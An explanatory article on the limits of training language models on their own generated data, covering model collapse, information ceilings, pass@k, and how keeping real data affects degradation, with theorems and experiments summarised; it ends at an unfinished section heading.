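# The limits of training AI models on data they generate themselves

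## What does it mean to train a model on its own output?

Synthetic data is training data produced by an automated procedure, usually an AI model, rather than by people or measurement. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use it throughout training. Models write practice questions, worked solutions, conversations and grades, and other models train on them. Data is self-generated if the model that trains on it, or an earlier version of that model, wrote it. "Synthetic" refers only to the data's origin and does not mean fake, as Li, Sun and Deng (2026) stress in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*: a solution that a model wrote is synthetic even if an automatic check accepted it.

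Developers train models on generated text partly because human text may run short. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a projection that training sets will use up the public stock of human text around 2028. Generated data also costs less than paying people to write examples, and developers can specify its style and difficulty.

Two claims about the limits of this practice recur in the research. The degradation claim is that models get worse when successive generations train on earlier models' output. The ceiling claim is that generated data can contain only information already in the generating model or in whatever checks its output. Both are easier to state precisely with some background on how language models work.

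### Models as probability distributions

A language model is a probability distribution over text: it assigns every possible sequence of words a number for how likely that sequence is. "The cat sat" gets a much higher number than "sat cat the", to take the example that van Duijn and colleagues use. Nobody could store a number for every possible sentence, so the model splits the calculation up with the chain rule of probability:

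$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=P(w_1)\,P(w_2\mid w_1)\cdots P(w_n\mid w_1,\dots,w_{n-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of the next word, given the words so far. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network computes these probabilities using its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A model can have anywhere from millions to over a trillion parameters.

Training means adjusting a model's parameters. In pretraining, a program goes through a vast body of text and adjusts the parameters to give a higher probability to the token that came next. This stage is expensive and can take months for a large commercial model. The model ends up imitating the frequencies in its data, so it matters a lot who or what wrote that data. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as questions paired with good answers, and typically takes minutes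 to hours for a new task.

A program generates text from a model by drawing the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appending it, and repeating. This is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers. The rare cases in a distribution, such as an unusual surname or an uncommon disease, make up its tail. Sampling can miss these cases by chance. For example, a thousand draws will contain no instance of a one-in-a-thousand case about 37% of the time. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) explains that common settings for making output less random also cut improbable tokens, so the resulting text has a thinner tail than the model's own distribution.

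### Four uses of generated data

The generator is the model that writes the synthetic data. A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores the generator's output, such as a proof checker, a suite of software tests, a laboratory experiment, a person or another model. Ground truth is the correct answer as determined by the world or a proof, regardless of what any model outputs. Verifiers differ in how closely they track ground truth. A test suite can miss a bug, and a model acting as judge can make the same mistakes as the generator.

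Unfiltered recursive training has no verifier. Suppose a hotel owner has a chatbot describe the rooms, and it writes that the breakfast room overlooks the lake. A crawler copies the page into a dataset, a developer trains a new model on the dataset, and another hotel later uses that model to write its own page. Nobody in this chain checks whether the breakfast room overlooks the lake. Developers do clean web text, for instance by removing duplicates and menus, but that does not test whether a sentence is true. The situation is common. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates from a sample of 5.1 million pages that about 24% of web pages open to crawlers contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the previous two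 years. It was 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links pointing to them and 11.6% on the most central ones.

These figures overstate how much of a new model's training data is machine-written, because they count pages that a person wrote and a model only polished, and because developers give extra weight to sources such as books and Wikipedia. Xie and Hu describe the general case as a mixture in which a fraction λ of each round's data comes from the previous model and the rest from people. When the data comes from the web, as in the hotel example, λ is well below 1, though some laboratory experiments on degradation set it to exactly 1.

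Generated data can also pass from a teacher model to a student model, a process called distillation. For example, a bank that wants a small, cheap model to answer questions about lost cards might have a large model write thousands of sample replies, then fine-tune the small one on them. With full access to the teacher, the student can learn to match the teacher's probabilities for every token. If the teacher is a commercial model, the bank usually sees only its text, so distillation becomes ordinary fine-tuning on that text. The method is also used for large models. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) cites K2 as a large model for which synthetic data played a central role in development. The strongest teacher does not always produce the best student. Van Duijn and colleagues describe small models that learned more from the short reasoning of a weaker teacher than from the long reasoning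 of a leading one.

Generate-check-retrain adds a verifier. A model writes ten worked solutions to every exercise in a school algebra book, a script compares the final answers with the key at the back, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the solutions that match. (A solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning gets through as well.) Li and colleagues write the effect of the check as a formula. If $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the model's probability of giving answer $y$ to question $x$, and $a(x,y)$ is 1 for answers that pass and 0 for the rest, then the new training data follows

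$$\pi_{\text{acc}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi(y\mid x)\,a(x,y)$$

The check changes the proportions of the model's answers in the training set, but it cannot add an answer the model never sampled.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the verifier's results more directly. For example, a model might be asked to write a spreadsheet formula that adds sales tax to an invoice. The model writes a batch of attempts, and a program runs each one on invoices with known totals and awards a point for a correct result. Training then raises the probability of attempts that scored above the batch average and lowers the probability of those that scored below it. The model therefore also learns from failures, which generate-check-retrain discards. If every attempt fails, however, all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing from the batch.

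### Success in k attempts

How often a batch contains at least one success is therefore a basic quantity in this field, and researchers call it pass@k. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem one time in twenty will usually fail on a single attempt, but with $p = 0.05$ and $k = 64$, the formula gives a probability of about 0.96 that at least one of 64 attempts is correct. As *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains, the attempts must be independent draws from the model, so the formula does not apply when failed attempts are included in the model's input for the next one.

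The measure became standard through Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who tested OpenAI's early programming model Codex on 164 hand-written problems. Their three illustrative problems had single-attempt success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. In 64 attempts, a success is all but certain at 0.17 and has only about a 27% chance at 0.005. Averages hide this spread. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each. Had every problem had that same success rate, 100 samples would have solved practically all of them; the actual figure was 70.2%, because on some problems Codex hardly ever succeeded. (For the same reason, researchers do not put an average into the formula. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem, counted the correct ones, and worked out the chance that a random selection of $k$ would include one.)

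A high pass@k is of little use without a way to find the correct attempt. Chen and colleagues compared two ways of choosing an attempt, using a further fine-tuned version of Codex that solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. When they drew 100 samples and kept the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%. When they used the unit tests to choose, it solved 77.5%. The samples came from the same model in both cases, so the 33-point gap shows how much a good verifier helps.

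Pass@k also helps distinguish elicitation, which brings out an ability a model already has, from acquisition, which gives it one it lacked. If training raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from $p = 0.05$ to $p = 0.9$, users will notice a large improvement, but the old model would very probably have solved it within 64 attempts, so this looks like elicitation. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that a better score after training does not by itself establish whether the model has a new ability. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) calls acquisition "teaching" and argues that distinguishing it from elicitation is essential for judging what a model can do and how safe it is.

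The line between them is less sharp than it sounds. Unless the sampling settings rule some tokens out, a language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, including proofs and recipes nobody has written. An answer with a probability of one in a trillion is absent in practice, but the model could still produce it. To say that a model "knows" something therefore means that it produces it often enough for someone to use, and how often is enough depends on how many attempts they can make and how well they can check them.

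### The degradation claim and the ceiling claim

The degradation claim concerns many rounds of training. Xie and Hu say that common patterns take up more and more of the output, rare ones dwindle, and the text grows uniform. This is usually called model collapse, a term that became widely known through a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. Xie and Hu claim that collapse is inevitable for models that train only on synthetic data, and that there is almost no recovery from it.

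The ceiling claim concerns what can enter the training data in any round. It rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem stating that no computation on a set of data can add information about the source the data came from. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) notes that this seems to imply that self-training cannot "create information not already in the model". Yet self-training sometimes improves models. The leading explanation, according to the same paper, is that models contain hidden knowledge that ordinary use fails to reach. Under that explanation, the ceiling still exists but is higher than a model's everyday performance. Li and colleagues add that the theorem limits only closed loops, in which no outside signal shapes the data.

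Either claim could be true without the other. If each student in a chain copied its teacher's distribution perfectly, the models would neither improve nor degrade, however long the chain became, so there would be a ceiling without degradation. Degradation could also occur without a ceiling. Suppose successive models train on their own programs and stories, with a test suite screening only the programs. One model might find a sorting routine faster than any in the original data, which would exceed the ceiling, while the stories lost a few more rare words in every generation.

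*Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) shows why evidence on one claim settles little about the other. Lee and Liang gave Qwen3-4B, a small model, tens of thousands of questions without answers. The model wrote up to eight solutions per question, then judged each solution up to five times on each of three kinds of check. Lee and Liang fine-tuned the model only on solutions that passed every time. Its single-attempt accuracy rose by 10.0 and 6.7 percentage points on two mathematics competitions, and its science and coding scores also rose. When they skipped the checks and trained the model on everything it had written, its coding scores fell below their starting level.

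Self-generated data made the same model better or worse depending on the filter. The gains are not evidence against a ceiling, because elicitation alone could produce them. They also came from a single round, so they are weak evidence about what a tenth would do. The loop was not fully closed, because the questions came from outside and the researchers chose which version of the model to keep by its scores on exams with known answers. Unfiltered data does not always do harm. Lee and Liang cite earlier work in which a model's unchecked output improved its programming.

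Both claims bear on who could make a model dangerous. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and train it further. Suppose someone with no scientific training wants such a model to give hazardous help that it cannot yet give. This person has no expert data and cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, so the only training material is the model's own output. If the ceiling claim held without exception, that output would contain nothing the model lacked, and if the degradation claim also held, each further round of training would make the model worse. The person might still elicit dangerous knowledge already in the model, but could not add to it. How reassuring this is depends on the exceptions, especially on whether a verifier can replace the person's missing expertise.

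## Why does repeated training on generated data degrade a model?

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., *Nature*, 2024) defines model collapse as a process in which each generation's output pollutes the next generation's training data. In early collapse, a model begins to lose the rare cases in the tail of the original distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original distribution and usually varies much less. Early collapse is easy to miss because a model that has lost only rare cases can still do well on a test of common ones.

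The paper attributes collapse to three kinds of error. Statistical approximation error comes from finite samples. A dataset drawn from a model never matches the model's probabilities exactly, and it misses some rare cases. Functional expressivity error occurs when a model cannot represent the true distribution. For example, a model that can only represent a single bell curve cannot correctly fit data with two separate humps, however much data there is. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may favour some solutions over others even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

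The errors can make one another worse. A model that fits its data badly may give high probability to text unlike anything in its training set, and sampling then puts that text into the next training set as if it were real. Shumailov and colleagues treat sampling error as the primary cause because it recurs in every round. If limited expressivity were the only problem, the first model would replace the two humps with the bell curve, and every later model would copy that curve perfectly.

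### How resampling loses a rare case

Sampling error alone can degrade a distribution, even if the model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a fair die that someone rolls ten times without getting a 2, which happens about 16% of the time. If they then reweight the die to match those rolls, it can never show a 2 again.

The same thing can happen to the one-in-a-thousand case from earlier, which a dataset of 1,000 examples misses with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If the dataset misses it, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and it can't reappear unless someone adds fresh data. If it survives, it can still disappear in the next round, with a risk of 37% if it appeared once and about 13% if it appeared twice. The chance that the case has disappeared rises to 53% after two rounds and 84% after ten.

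Because every sample is a fair draw, the expected number of copies of the case stays at one when averaged over many parallel chains of models, but each individual chain is distorted. After ten rounds, the case is missing from 84% of the chains and appears about six times, on average, in the rest.

Every chain eventually produces only one outcome. In each round, there is some chance that all 1,000 draws come out the same. That chance never falls below a fixed positive number, so this will happen at some point with probability 1. Every later model then produces only that outcome, a condition mathematicians call an absorbing state. An outcome's final share is either 0 or 1, and its average share across chains never changes, so its chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability. The one-in-a-thousand case therefore has a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming the only thing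 the model produces.

Total collapse through resampling can take a very long time. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that a word that occurred $\lambda$ times in the original data survives $k$ rounds with probability at least $1-e^{-\lambda/k}$. For a word that occurred 100 times, this is over 99.99% after ten rounds and at least 63% after a hundred. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that the expected time to total collapse in this simple model grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. They estimate that with as much text as the web holds, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Total collapse is therefore not a practical concern, but the loss of rare items could be, since many names and facts occur only once or twice even in a very large body of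 text.

### Why the variance goes to zero

Shumailov and colleagues prove a similar result for continuous data. In each round, a program draws a fixed number of samples $M$, estimates their mean and variance, and uses the estimates to define a Gaussian (a bell curve) from which it draws the next round's samples. If $\mu_n$ and $\Sigma_n$ are the estimates at generation $n$ and $\mathcal{D}_0$ is the original distribution, then as $n$ grows

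$$\Sigma_n \to 0 \ \text{ with probability 1},\qquad \mathbb{E}\!\left[W_2^2\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_n,\Sigma_n),\mathcal{D}_0\big)\right]\to\infty$$

Here $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

It may seem strange that the variance vanishes, because the estimates are unbiased: on average, each equals the variance of the curve that produced the samples. The explanation is that the errors multiply. For one-dimensional data, Suresh and colleagues write the step from one round to the next as

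$$\sigma_{k+1}^2=\sigma_k^2\cdot\frac{\chi^2_{M-1}}{M-1}$$

where $\chi^2_{M-1}$ is a chi-squared random variable, so the fraction is a random factor with an average of 1. Repeated multiplication by such factors usually shrinks a number. For example, if the factor is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, its average is 1, but one of each gives $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. Most chains shrink towards zero, while a few grow enormous and keep the average where it was. In terms of logarithms, the factor's logarithm has a negative average, so the logarithm of the variance drifts steadily down. With 100 samples per round, the typical variance falls by about 1% a round and halves in roughly 70 rounds. Suresh and colleagues prove that the time to collapse grows roughly linearly with the number of samples.

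The distance diverges for a different reason. Each round's estimate of the mean is slightly off, and the next round starts from that wrong value, so the mean takes a random walk. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this drift, rather than the loss of the tails, makes the expected distance diverge. The drift is still more limited than the theorem suggests. Suresh and colleagues show that the mean in any single chain settles down because its steps shrink along with the variance, so a typical chain ends as a spike at a fixed, wrong value. The average distance is infinite in the limit only because the variance explodes in rare chains.

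Simulations show the same pattern in slightly more complex models. In *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), the preprint of the *Nature* paper, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fitted a model to two clusters of points, then refitted it each round to 1,000 new points drawn from the previous fit. The fit was badly distorted by round 50 and had shrunk almost to a single point by round 2,000. They also retrained a variational autoencoder, a type of image generator, on its own pictures of handwritten digits. By generation 20, the pictures looked like blends of all the digits.

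### The experiment on a language model

In their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations became the training data for the next generation. They did this for nine generations, with five runs that kept no original data and five that mixed in a random 10% of it every generation.

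The measure of performance was perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. The model scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on real articles.

The size of the damage is unclear. The paper says that models trained without original data lost performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This probably means that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, to between 54 and 62, since it started at 34 and so could not have gone from 20 to 28. That reading roughly fits the paper's chart, whose axis runs from 35 to 60. For the models trained with 10% of the original data, the chart's axis runs only from 32 to 42, and the paper calls the degradation minor. Schaeffer and colleagues read the results as an initial rise followed by a partial recovery, to a plateau about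 12.5% to 50% above the first model's perplexity, or about 38 to 51. On any of these readings, even the worst generation predicted Wikipedia text much better than OPT-125m did before fine-tuning.

Shumailov and colleagues used the first model to score the output of later ones. Over successive generations, the models produced more text that the first model rated as highly probable, but also more that it would practically never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a garbled but relevant account of revival architecture, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Repetition was common but did not cause the decline, since perplexity doubled when the researchers penalised repeated phrases.

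Whether the OPT-125m results count as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions in use. In their view, the results do not show collapse if the term means that error keeps growing or that the tail of the real data disappears, but they do if it means that the model produces text with no counterpart in the real data.

The set-up was also quite artificial. The model was tiny by current standards, and in the main setting each generation's data entirely replaced the previous generation's. The researchers generated text by beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step and outputs the best one at the end. Because beam search favours probable text instead of drawing at random, the experiment does not isolate the effect of resampling that the theorems describe. The prompts came from the original articles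 in every generation, which kept the output tied to real text and probably made the loop milder than a real one. The theorems also concern an unlimited number of generations, while the preprint reports only early signs of collapse in the fine-tuned models.

### A cut tail and the scaling laws

Common ways of generating text remove rare cases much faster than chance does. In 2024, researchers worked out what this would do to scaling laws, the empirical formulas that developers use to predict how a model's error falls as its training data grows. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, analysed a toy learner that memorises its examples and fails on anything it has not seen. The $i$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, with $\beta>1$, which is roughly how word frequencies behave. If the generator produces only the $k$ most common items, then a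 student trained on $T$ generated examples has a test error of about

$$E \approx T^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}+k^{-(\beta-1)}$$

The first term falls as the dataset grows. The second is the share of real cases that lie beyond the cut, and no amount of generated data reduces it. With $\beta = 3/2$ and a cut after the 10,000th item, for example, the error never falls below about 0.01 (ignoring constants), and more generated data helps little after about a million examples.

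Even without a deliberate cut, a generator trained on $T_0$ examples effectively cuts off the distribution at around rank $T_0^{1/\beta}$, because those examples probably include nothing rarer. In Dohmatob and colleagues' derivation, this part of the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. They observed a similar flattening in Llama2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, when they fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text and then on its own output. They also trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. With clean data it learned new divisors in bursts, but with generated data some of those bursts never happened.

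The analysis explains why a student can stop improving even though each new batch of data looks fine. But it assumes a learner that only memorises, which makes it pessimistic about language models, since they can often handle a new case by combining things they have seen. The plateau also depends on having no real data. In the same theory, including even a small share of real data eventually makes the error fall again.

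### What disappears first from language

Two studies from 2026 found changes that mostly go in a consistent direction, which suggests that chance is not the only cause. If it were, different runs would lose different words, and on average no kind of word would become more common while another became rarer.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested whether a theory of how human languages change also applies to language models. According to the theory, when each learner picks up a language from the previous learner's speech, small preferences add up, and the language drifts towards whatever learners find easiest. The researchers ran LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B through ten generations. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. Because each copy started from the same model, damage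 could pass from one generation to the next only through the data.

After ten generations of training on generated data, the rarest quarter of 50 English sentence constructions in LLaMA-2 kept 32% of its original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context and the speaker's purpose, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic grammatical patterns such as simple transitive sentences. Irregular English verb forms became 43% less common. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while the much more common "went" mostly survived to the tenth. Verbs and word endings also became more regular in German and Turkish.

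One result does not fit a story of steady decay. Guo and colleagues measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over the first three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The early rise could have come from the removal of noise in the human text, so they repeated the experiment with artificial text that was already completely regular. The score still rose slightly before it fell. Their explanation is that retraining first simplifies the language into more regular patterns and then, with no pressure to communicate anything, erodes the patterns too. (Filtering the passages for usefulness in tasks such as question answering kept the score up, while discarding passages at random did not.)

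Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, tracked 17 features of English in five models of 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters over eleven generations. In GPT-2, the smallest, connectives such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled in frequency, and hedges such as "perhaps" rose by 44%. Passives fell by 56%, subjunctives by 53% and question marks by 92%. Liu argues that a model has to make several correct grammatical choices in a row to produce a structure such as a passive, so it produces these structures too rarely, and each round of training compounds the shortfall. Across all five models, the number of nested grammatical relations that a feature requires predicted its decline better than its frequency did (correlations of 0.54 and 0.23).

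The growth of surface markers is better established than the loss of complex grammar. In the largest model, surface markers more than quadrupled on average, but features involving clause structure fell by only 3% and subjunctives rose slightly. Liu's prompts were all beginnings of statements, which probably exaggerated the loss of questions. But the pattern seems specific to generated data, because it disappeared when Liu trained GPT-2 on fresh human text in every round.

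The studies differ on how much rarity matters. In Guo and colleagues' data, a construction's frequency predicted its survival well, with a correlation of 0.73. The results may differ because the studies chose different features, or because Liu kept training the same model from round to round, so changes in its parameters also accumulated. The results are similar where the studies overlap most directly. In Liu's GPT-2 runs, regular past-tense verbs rose by 80%, while irregular ones fell by 52%.

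Standard measurements could easily miss this degradation. In GPT-2's output, sentence trees became 45% deeper and vocabulary 10% more varied, so the text was getting richer by these measures. The model's perplexity on its own output also fell from 41 to 13, which would normally look like progress.

### Collapse without learning errors

Image generators show that a small, systematic flaw can cause collapse even if learning is perfect and data unlimited. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The calculation becomes unstable near the end, so developers stop it slightly early, which leaves a trace of noise in the result. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, studied what happens when a share $\alpha$ of each generation's training data is real and the rest comes from the previous model. They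 assumed that the model makes no other errors and proved that the chain converges to

$$p_\infty=\alpha B_1+\alpha(1-\alpha)B_2+\alpha(1-\alpha)^2B_3+\cdots$$

where $B_j$ is the distribution of the real data after the leftover noise has blurred it $j$ times. In other words, the final model produces a mixture of real data at different levels of blur. If half the training data is real, then half of the mixture has gone through one round of blurring, a quarter through two, an eighth through three, and so on. As the real share approaches zero, the result approaches pure noise.

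Fine detail disappears much faster than coarse structure, for the same reason that repeated photocopying ruins small print before headlines. Every diffusion chain with the same settings heads for the same limit, whereas each chain in the resampling example ends on a single outcome picked by chance. An easy fix may be to stop generation a little later in each round, so that the leftover noise shrinks towards zero. Khelifa and colleagues prove that the accumulated blur then eventually vanishes too, at least in the idealised case with no other errors.

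## Does keeping real data prevent the damage?

Most of the experiments described so far discard each generation's training data before training the next model. On the web, however, most old pages stay online as new ones appear. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacement, where each model trains only on the previous model's output, with accumulation, where each model trains on the original real data plus the output of every earlier model. They found that error keeps growing under replacement but stays below a fixed limit under accumulation.

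### Ten generations of linear regression

The proof concerns linear regression, which predicts a number, such as a house price, from a weighted sum of inputs, such as floor area and age. The first model learns from $T$ real examples with $d$ inputs each, and the answers contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The fitted model then produces new answers for the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same size, and these become training data for the next model. The first model's expected squared error is

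$$E_1=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}$$

After $n$ generations, the error is

$$E_{\text{replace}}=n\,E_1,\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}}=\Big(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots+\tfrac1{n^2}\Big)E_1<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1\approx 1.645\,E_1$$

Under replacement, each model retains all the earlier errors and adds a new one of the same average size. Under accumulation, generation $i$'s new batch makes up only $1/i$ of the pooled data, so its noise moves the fit $1/i$ as much and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. After ten generations, the squared error has grown by a factor of 10 under replacement and about 1.55 under accumulation.

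Some of this advantage comes from having more data. To isolate this effect, Gerstgrasser and colleagues also analysed replacement with a growing dataset, in which the model in round $i$ trains on $i$ times as many examples, all from its immediate predecessor. The error then grows like the logarithm of $n$, much more slowly than under plain replacement but still without limit.

The table gives each error as a multiple of the first model's error. The last column shows roughly what the error would be with the same amount of real data, if examples far outnumber inputs.

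| Generations | Replace | Replace, growing dataset | Accumulate | Only real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

Keeping the original data and adding each generation's output to it limits the damage, but the generated data never helps. After ten generations, the model is trained on ten times as much data as the first one and is still 55% worse, so a developer would do better to train on the original data alone.

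### The same comparison in neural networks

Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the comparison with small language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these stories, so even the "real" data was synthetic. In each round, the researchers sampled a new dataset of the same size from the latest model and trained another model from scratch.

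The smallest model started with a cross-entropy loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of 1.82. By the fourth generation, the loss had risen to 2.39 under replacement and fallen to 1.74 under accumulation. Replacement with a growing dataset gave 2.18, between the two, as the theory predicts. By the tenth generation under plain replacement, the loss was 2.91, so perplexity had tripled from about 6 to 18. The 125-million-parameter model followed the same pattern over four generations.

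The small improvement under accumulation may have come from longer training rather than from anything the models learned from generated stories, since later models had larger datasets and so took more training steps. The sampling settings also had a large effect. When the researchers made the smallest model's output much less random, ten generations of replacement raised the loss to 9.85, a perplexity of about 19,000. This fits the earlier finding that cutting the tail does far more harm than losing rare cases by chance.

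Results for images were less reassuring. The researchers trained variational autoencoders on photographs of faces. Under replacement, the models ended up producing essentially one face. Under accumulation, error still rose, though much more slowly, and glasses and other accessories mostly disappeared from the generated faces. The model could still reproduce a photograph of someone wearing glasses, but it rarely generated new faces with them, so a later model trained on its output would have few examples of them to learn from.

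### How a small synthetic share can stop progress

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion, also from linear regression: even 1% synthetic data can eventually make additional data useless. They analysed training on $n$ examples, of which a share $p_2$ follows a slightly wrong rule. When examples far outnumber inputs, the error is about

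$$E\approx \sigma^2\frac{d}{n}+p_2^2c^2$$

where $c^2$ is the average squared gap between the wrong rule's answers and the right ones. The first term vanishes as the dataset grows, but the second does not. The regression cannot tell which examples are synthetic, so it settles on a blend of the two rules. The blend is off by $p_2$ times the gap, and squaring gives $p_2^2c^2$.

Suppose there are 100 inputs, and $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ both equal 1. With 10% synthetic data, the floor is 0.01, and the first term falls to that level at 10,000 examples. With 1%, the floor is 0.0001, and the first term doesn't fall that far until there are a million examples. So the 1% claim is correct in this model, but such a small share does little harm until the dataset is very large. Giving the synthetic examples less weight lowers the floor but doesn't remove it unless the weight is zero.

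The evidence from language models is weaker. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of children's stories and another GPT-2 model's imitations of them. When a moderate share of the data was synthetic, the models improved more slowly as data was added. The researchers expected the improvement to eventually plateau or become much slower, but the experiment did not establish either.

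These results are compatible with those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who asked whether error keeps growing from one generation to the next. Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether error keeps falling as data is added. In the table above, error under accumulation also flattens out, while error with only real data keeps falling.

The assumptions also differ. In the accumulation model, generated answers are wrong only because earlier models had limited data, so a larger original dataset shrinks every error in the chain. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the gap $c^2$ stays the same no matter how much data there is. The main question is therefore whether a generator's flaws shrink as its own training data grows. More data reduces errors from small samples but doesn't restore a tail cut off by the sampling settings, so I expect real generators to have some flaws of each kind.

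### Fresh real data in every round

Neither analysis quite matches the web, where people and models both keep adding text. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. In each round, a share $\alpha$ of the new examples comes from the latest model and the rest is real data. All the data accumulates, and the learner cannot tell which examples came from a model.

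For the simple task of estimating an average, keeping some real data in every round eventually brings the error to zero, though sometimes very slowly. If less than half of each round is synthetic, the squared error falls roughly in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ rounds, as it would with only real data. Above half, it falls like $1/t^{2(1-\alpha)}$, where $\alpha$ is the synthetic fraction. With 90% synthetic data, halving the error takes about 32 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many for real data alone. With 100%, the error rises, again toward a limit of $\pi^2/6$ times its first-round value.

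A classifier can get permanently stuck on a wrong label. Suppose a model labels photographs of moles as harmless or dangerous, and one dangerous kind appears in one case in a thousand. The first dataset of 1,000 photographs may happen to miss it, and the model may then label it "harmless". Each later case of this kind is labeled by the previous model with probability $\alpha$ and by a doctor otherwise. Standard training picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the pooled data, so in effect the model learns whichever label is more common for this kind of mole. If $\alpha$ is above one half, the wrong labels tend to outnumber the right ones, and may do so forever. With $\alpha=0.75$, the chance that wrong labels are in the majority from the first later case onward, and always remain so, is one half.

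The error that Amin and colleagues prove will remain is small, at most one case in 8,000 for datasets of 1,000 examples. Here too, the model loses the tail of the distribution, but it can be right about everything else.

They also show that a different training method avoids the problem. If a label differs from the one the previous model would have given, it must be real. An algorithm that uses this fact drives the error towards zero for any synthetic share below 100%, ignoring how much computation it needs. But the developer needs a copy of the previous model, and all the synthetic data must come from that model. Synthetic text on the web comes from many companies' models, so the method does not directly apply to it.

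Accumulation can also fail when a program selects variables before fitting a model. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies programs that first select the variables that look most relevant and then fit a model to those alone. One of its datasets has measurements of 4,088 genes for only 71 samples. Generated labels can change which genes look relevant, and no later step can use a gene that the program has discarded. Accumulating data helps only if the relevant genes still rank above the others in the pooled data. If the ranking has reversed, a larger sample makes the program more likely to select the wrong genes.

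### A game against an adversary

In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) asked what a generator can guarantee in the worst case. In their game, an adversary secretly picks a language from a known collection and reveals valid sentences one at a time. The generator wins if, from some point on, it produces only valid sentences that have not yet appeared. With replay, the adversary may also feed the generator's past output back to it, including its mistakes.

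The effect depends on how strong a guarantee the generator has to meet:

- If one fixed number of examples is enough for every language in the collection, replay makes no difference, and the number stays the same.
- If the number may depend on the language, replay can make the guarantee impossible for some infinite collections.
- If the generator only has to succeed eventually, replay is harmless for any collection whose languages can be listed one by one, but not for some larger collections.
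- If the generator has to commit to a whole language from the collection instead of producing single sentences, replay can defeat it even when there are finitely many candidates.

Once the generator has produced a sentence, seeing it again is no longer evidence that it is valid, because it may be an old mistake coming back. These theorems provide little information about how likely trouble is on the web, where nobody is choosing the worst possible sequence of documents. The positive results are also limited, because winning requires sentences to be valid and new but not varied, so a generator could win while ignoring most of the language.

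### What counts as collapse?

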